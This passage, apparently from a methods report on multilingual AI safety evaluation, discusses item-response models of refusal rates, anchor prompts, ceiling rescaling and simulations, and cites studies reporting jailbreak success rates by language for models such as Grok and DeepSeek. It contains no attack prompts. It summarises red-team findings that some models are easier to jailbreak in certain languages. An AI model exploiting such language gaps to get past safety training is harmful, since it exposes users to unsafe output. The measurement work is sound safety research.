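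An evaluator can apply the equation to a safety intervention by entering the system with and without the intervention as two configurations. The effect in each language is the difference between the two configurations' values of θ + δ. If this difference is about equal across languages, the intervention worked about equally well in each on the latent scale, even if refusal rates changed by very different amounts. Zhang and colleagues did not test an intervention, though they suggest doing so as future work.

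#### Anchor prompts

The equation alone can't separate γ from τ, because raising a language's γ by 1 and lowering τ by 1 for every prompt in that language would leave all the predictions the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore needed anchors, which are prompts that are about equally hard in every language apart from the language's general effect. They first dropped the prompts with safe-answer rates below 5% or above 95%. This seems to have removed about half, since a later check of the candidates covers 158 of the 315. They then chose the 40 whose behaviour differed least between English and the other languages, and gave those a prior that kept τ very close to zero.

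When the researchers tried a traditional selection method without the 5–95% filter, the anchors covered too narrow a range of difficulty, and the estimates of γ and τ were almost inseparable (a correlation of 0.943). With the filter, the method found no anchors.

They tested their method on simulated data in which they knew the true anchors. When half the prompts differed between languages and the differences went equally in both directions, only 4% of the chosen anchors were wrong. When all the differences made prompts harder in translation, 60% were wrong, compared with 50% for a random choice. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because weak safety training in a language could easily make many prompts harder. With a mixture of directions like the one they estimated from the real data, 27% were wrong, though they point out that this estimate of the mixture depends on their choice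 of anchors.

#### Why they used binary scores

The judge graded answers from 1 to 5, but the researchers preferred a model that treated each answer as either safe or unsafe. Most grades were 1 or 5, so the middle grades added little, and an ordinal model ranked the configurations in nearly the same order. The binary model is therefore reasonable for ranking systems, but an evaluator looking for a small improvement near the ceiling should still try the ordinal model, which distinguishes a 4 from a 5.

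#### The configurations that were least safe in English

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Configurations of the same model behave very similarly, so the number of models better indicates how strong this evidence is. When the researchers kept only one configuration of each model, English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models.

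The Grok result is the most convincing because the gap is large and the rates are far from zero. DeepSeek's jailbreak success rate was only about 3%, or nine or ten of the 315 prompts, so a different result on a few prompts could change which language came last.

Grok might have seemed safer in other languages because it didn't understand the prompts. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, to check Grok's answers in four languages for signs that it hadn't understood the prompts.

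| Language | Answers showing incomprehension | Jailbreak success rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |

The overall figure of 2.2% matches the combined figure for the three low-resource languages. Even after the correction, English remained at least 6 points above the other languages. But the check could find only obvious failures, such as a request for a translation. If Grok misread a harmful question as harmless and answered it fluently, the answer counted as genuine.

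#### How well the model predicts new results

The researchers also hid some of the results and tried to predict them. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen safe answer a higher score than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

With a random fifth of the results hidden, the AUC was 0.940, compared with 0.896 for looking up how often other configurations had answered the same prompt safely in the same language. With a whole language hidden, the AUC was 0.875, while the lookup fell to 0.5 because it had no results in that language. The comparison did not include a stronger baseline, each prompt's average in the other nine languages, so some of the 0.875 may reflect only that prompts that are hard in one language tend to be hard in others. With a whole family of models hidden, the lookup did better, at 0.863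 compared with 0.834.

AUC measures ranking, so it doesn't show whether the model can estimate a small change near a limit. The predicted rates of safe answers typically differed from the observed rates by about 14 percentage points (a root-mean-square error of 0.136). Part of this difference is random variation in the observed rates, but the difference is far larger than the distance to the limit in many of the languages discussed earlier.

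#### Reference language and high refusal rates

Zhang and colleagues refitted the model nine times, each time replacing English with a different reference language. English was still the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations. The list of prompts with the largest values of τ was less stable. On average, two versions shared only about 55 of their top 100 prompts, so an evaluator who uses τ to find faulty translations should try more than one reference language.

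The model also treats safety as a single trait. High refusal rates could make that assumption look true by hiding differences between kinds of harm. To check, the researchers looked at the errors left after fitting the model. If resistance to fraud were a separate trait, for example, the errors on fraud prompts would rise and fall together. The correlation between errors within a category averaged 0.027, well below the usual warning level of 0.2. On a second set of prompts, XSafety, the evidence for a single trait barely met the researchers' own standard.

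### Rescaling by an estimated ceiling

Sometimes the effective ceiling differs between languages, as when mistranslation makes 30 of 100 harmful prompts harmless and limits the refusal rate to 70%. An evaluator can estimate the floor and ceiling for each language and rescale the scores:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Rescaling a refusal rate of 63% with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 70% gives 90%. The result depends on the estimated ceiling, most strongly when scores are close to it. If an intervention raises the rate from 63% to 67%, it closes 57% of the remaining gap with a ceiling of 70%, 80% with a ceiling of 68%, and only a third with a ceiling of 75%. Rescaled scores also remain between 0 and 1, so changes still shrink near the top unless the evaluator converts the scores to log-odds.

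Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, tested how much their results depended on such an estimate. They studied reasoning rather than safety, and asked whether models explain the same answer in the same way in different languages. They used software to turn each sentence into a list of numbers and measure the similarity between sentences in two languages. The range of these similarities varied between language pairs, so they set each pair's floor at the average similarity of unrelated sentences and its ceiling at the 90th percentile of similarity between sentences and their machine translations.

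They had used Claude Opus 4.6 both to write the explanations and to translate the sentences, which could have favoured some language pairs. So they re-estimated the ceilings for one dataset with a translator from Mistral. No ceiling moved by more than 0.013, the average similarity of the explanations changed by 0.002, and the order of the 21 pairs stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.89).

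Some pairs changed by more than the average. The Hindi–Vietnamese score rose by 0.023, a large change given that the original scores of all 21 pairs spanned only 0.08. That pair had scored lowest, but after the change the English–Hindi pair scored lower. The small change in the Hindi–Vietnamese ceiling could explain a rise of only about 0.005 under the formula, so something else may have differed between the two calculations.

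The researchers also allowed no estimated ceiling above 0.98. On a set of science problems, the estimates for all 21 pairs reached that limit, so the ceiling for that dataset was the value the researchers had chosen.

Sun and colleagues avoid most of these problems by basing their main conclusion on rankings within each language pair, which rescaling doesn't change. When they compared levels between pairs, they found that rescaling could account for up to 29% of the difference. An evaluator who compares safety gains between languages is always comparing levels, and so needs the same kind of check. At a minimum, the check should include a second way of estimating each ceiling and show the results for each language.

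### Simulate the same effect in every language

A simulation can address the artefact question directly: if the intervention had exactly the same latent effect everywhere, how often would the limits and chance produce the observed difference between groups? Zhang and colleagues' test of their anchors is a useful model, because they kept the real numbers of prompts, languages and repeated answers and changed only what they wanted to study. The steps are:

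1. Estimate each language's baseline on the latent scale. In every simulated run, draw a plausible value instead of reusing the best estimate. Otherwise a language with no observed failures will never fail in the simulation.
2. Estimate the shift from the languages with plenty of room, and add it to the baseline of every language.
3. Generate scores for both arms with the real scorer's limits, cut-offs and rounding, and with the real numbers of prompts and repeats. Answers to the same prompt should resemble each other as much as they do in the data.
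4. Form the groups by the same rule as the study, and calculate the change in each group and the difference between them.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and see where the observed results fall.

In an invented example, four languages have baseline refusal rates of 60, 70, 75 and 80%, and four others have 97, 98, 98 and 99%. Each language has 500 independent answers per arm. After the intervention, the average refusal rate rises by 12 points in the low-baseline group and 0.5 points in the high-baseline group, a difference of 11.5 points. A shift of about 0.7 log-odds units fits the gain in the low-baseline group.

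The table shows the results expected under that shift and under two rival explanations. The ranges should contain 95% of simulated results. They use the normal approximation and hold the baselines fixed, so a full simulation would give somewhat wider ranges.

| True effect in the high-baseline group | Gain in the high-baseline group (points) | Difference between groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same shift as the other group (+0.7) | +0.2 to +1.7 | 8.2 to 13.5 |
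| No effect | −0.9 to +0.9 | 9.1 to 14.5 |
| Equal and opposite shift (−0.7) | −3.0 to −0.9 | 11.0 to 16.5 |

If the shift is the same everywhere, the expected difference is 10.8 points, and about 63% of simulated differences are at least as far from that value as the observed 11.5. The ceiling could therefore account for the whole difference. But nearly all of the difference comes from the low-baseline group, so 11.5 is also inside the other two ranges, and the match shows only that an equal effect is possible.

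The gain in the high-baseline group is more informative. A gain of 0.5 points is consistent with an equal effect or no effect, and is strong evidence against equal and opposite harm. The evaluator should report that the ceiling may have hidden a real benefit, and that more answers or harder prompts are needed to tell whether it did. A gain of 1.5 points would have favoured an equal effect over none. A fall of 2 points would have ruled out the ceiling as the explanation, because a limit on improvement cannot produce harm.

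The evaluator should repeat the simulation with another curve. If a normal curve replaces the logistic one and the low-baseline group gains the same amount, the expected gain in the high-baseline group is 1.3 points instead of 1.0. Letting the true effect vary a little between languages also helps, because a simulation with identical effects will produce too narrow a range and lead the evaluator to reject the equal-effect explanation too often.

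For the 16-language study, the simulation would have to generate the three parts of CPI separately, each with its own floor, and then combine them using Fukui's fixed averages and standard deviations. It would also have to sort the simulated languages by the direction of their change, as he did, because sorting alone creates most of the gap between the groups. An equal shift on the latent scale moves the expected monologue share in the same direction in every language, so only noise could make the simulated share fall in English and rise in Chinese and French. An analyst could estimate how often that would happen from the deposited run-level scores.
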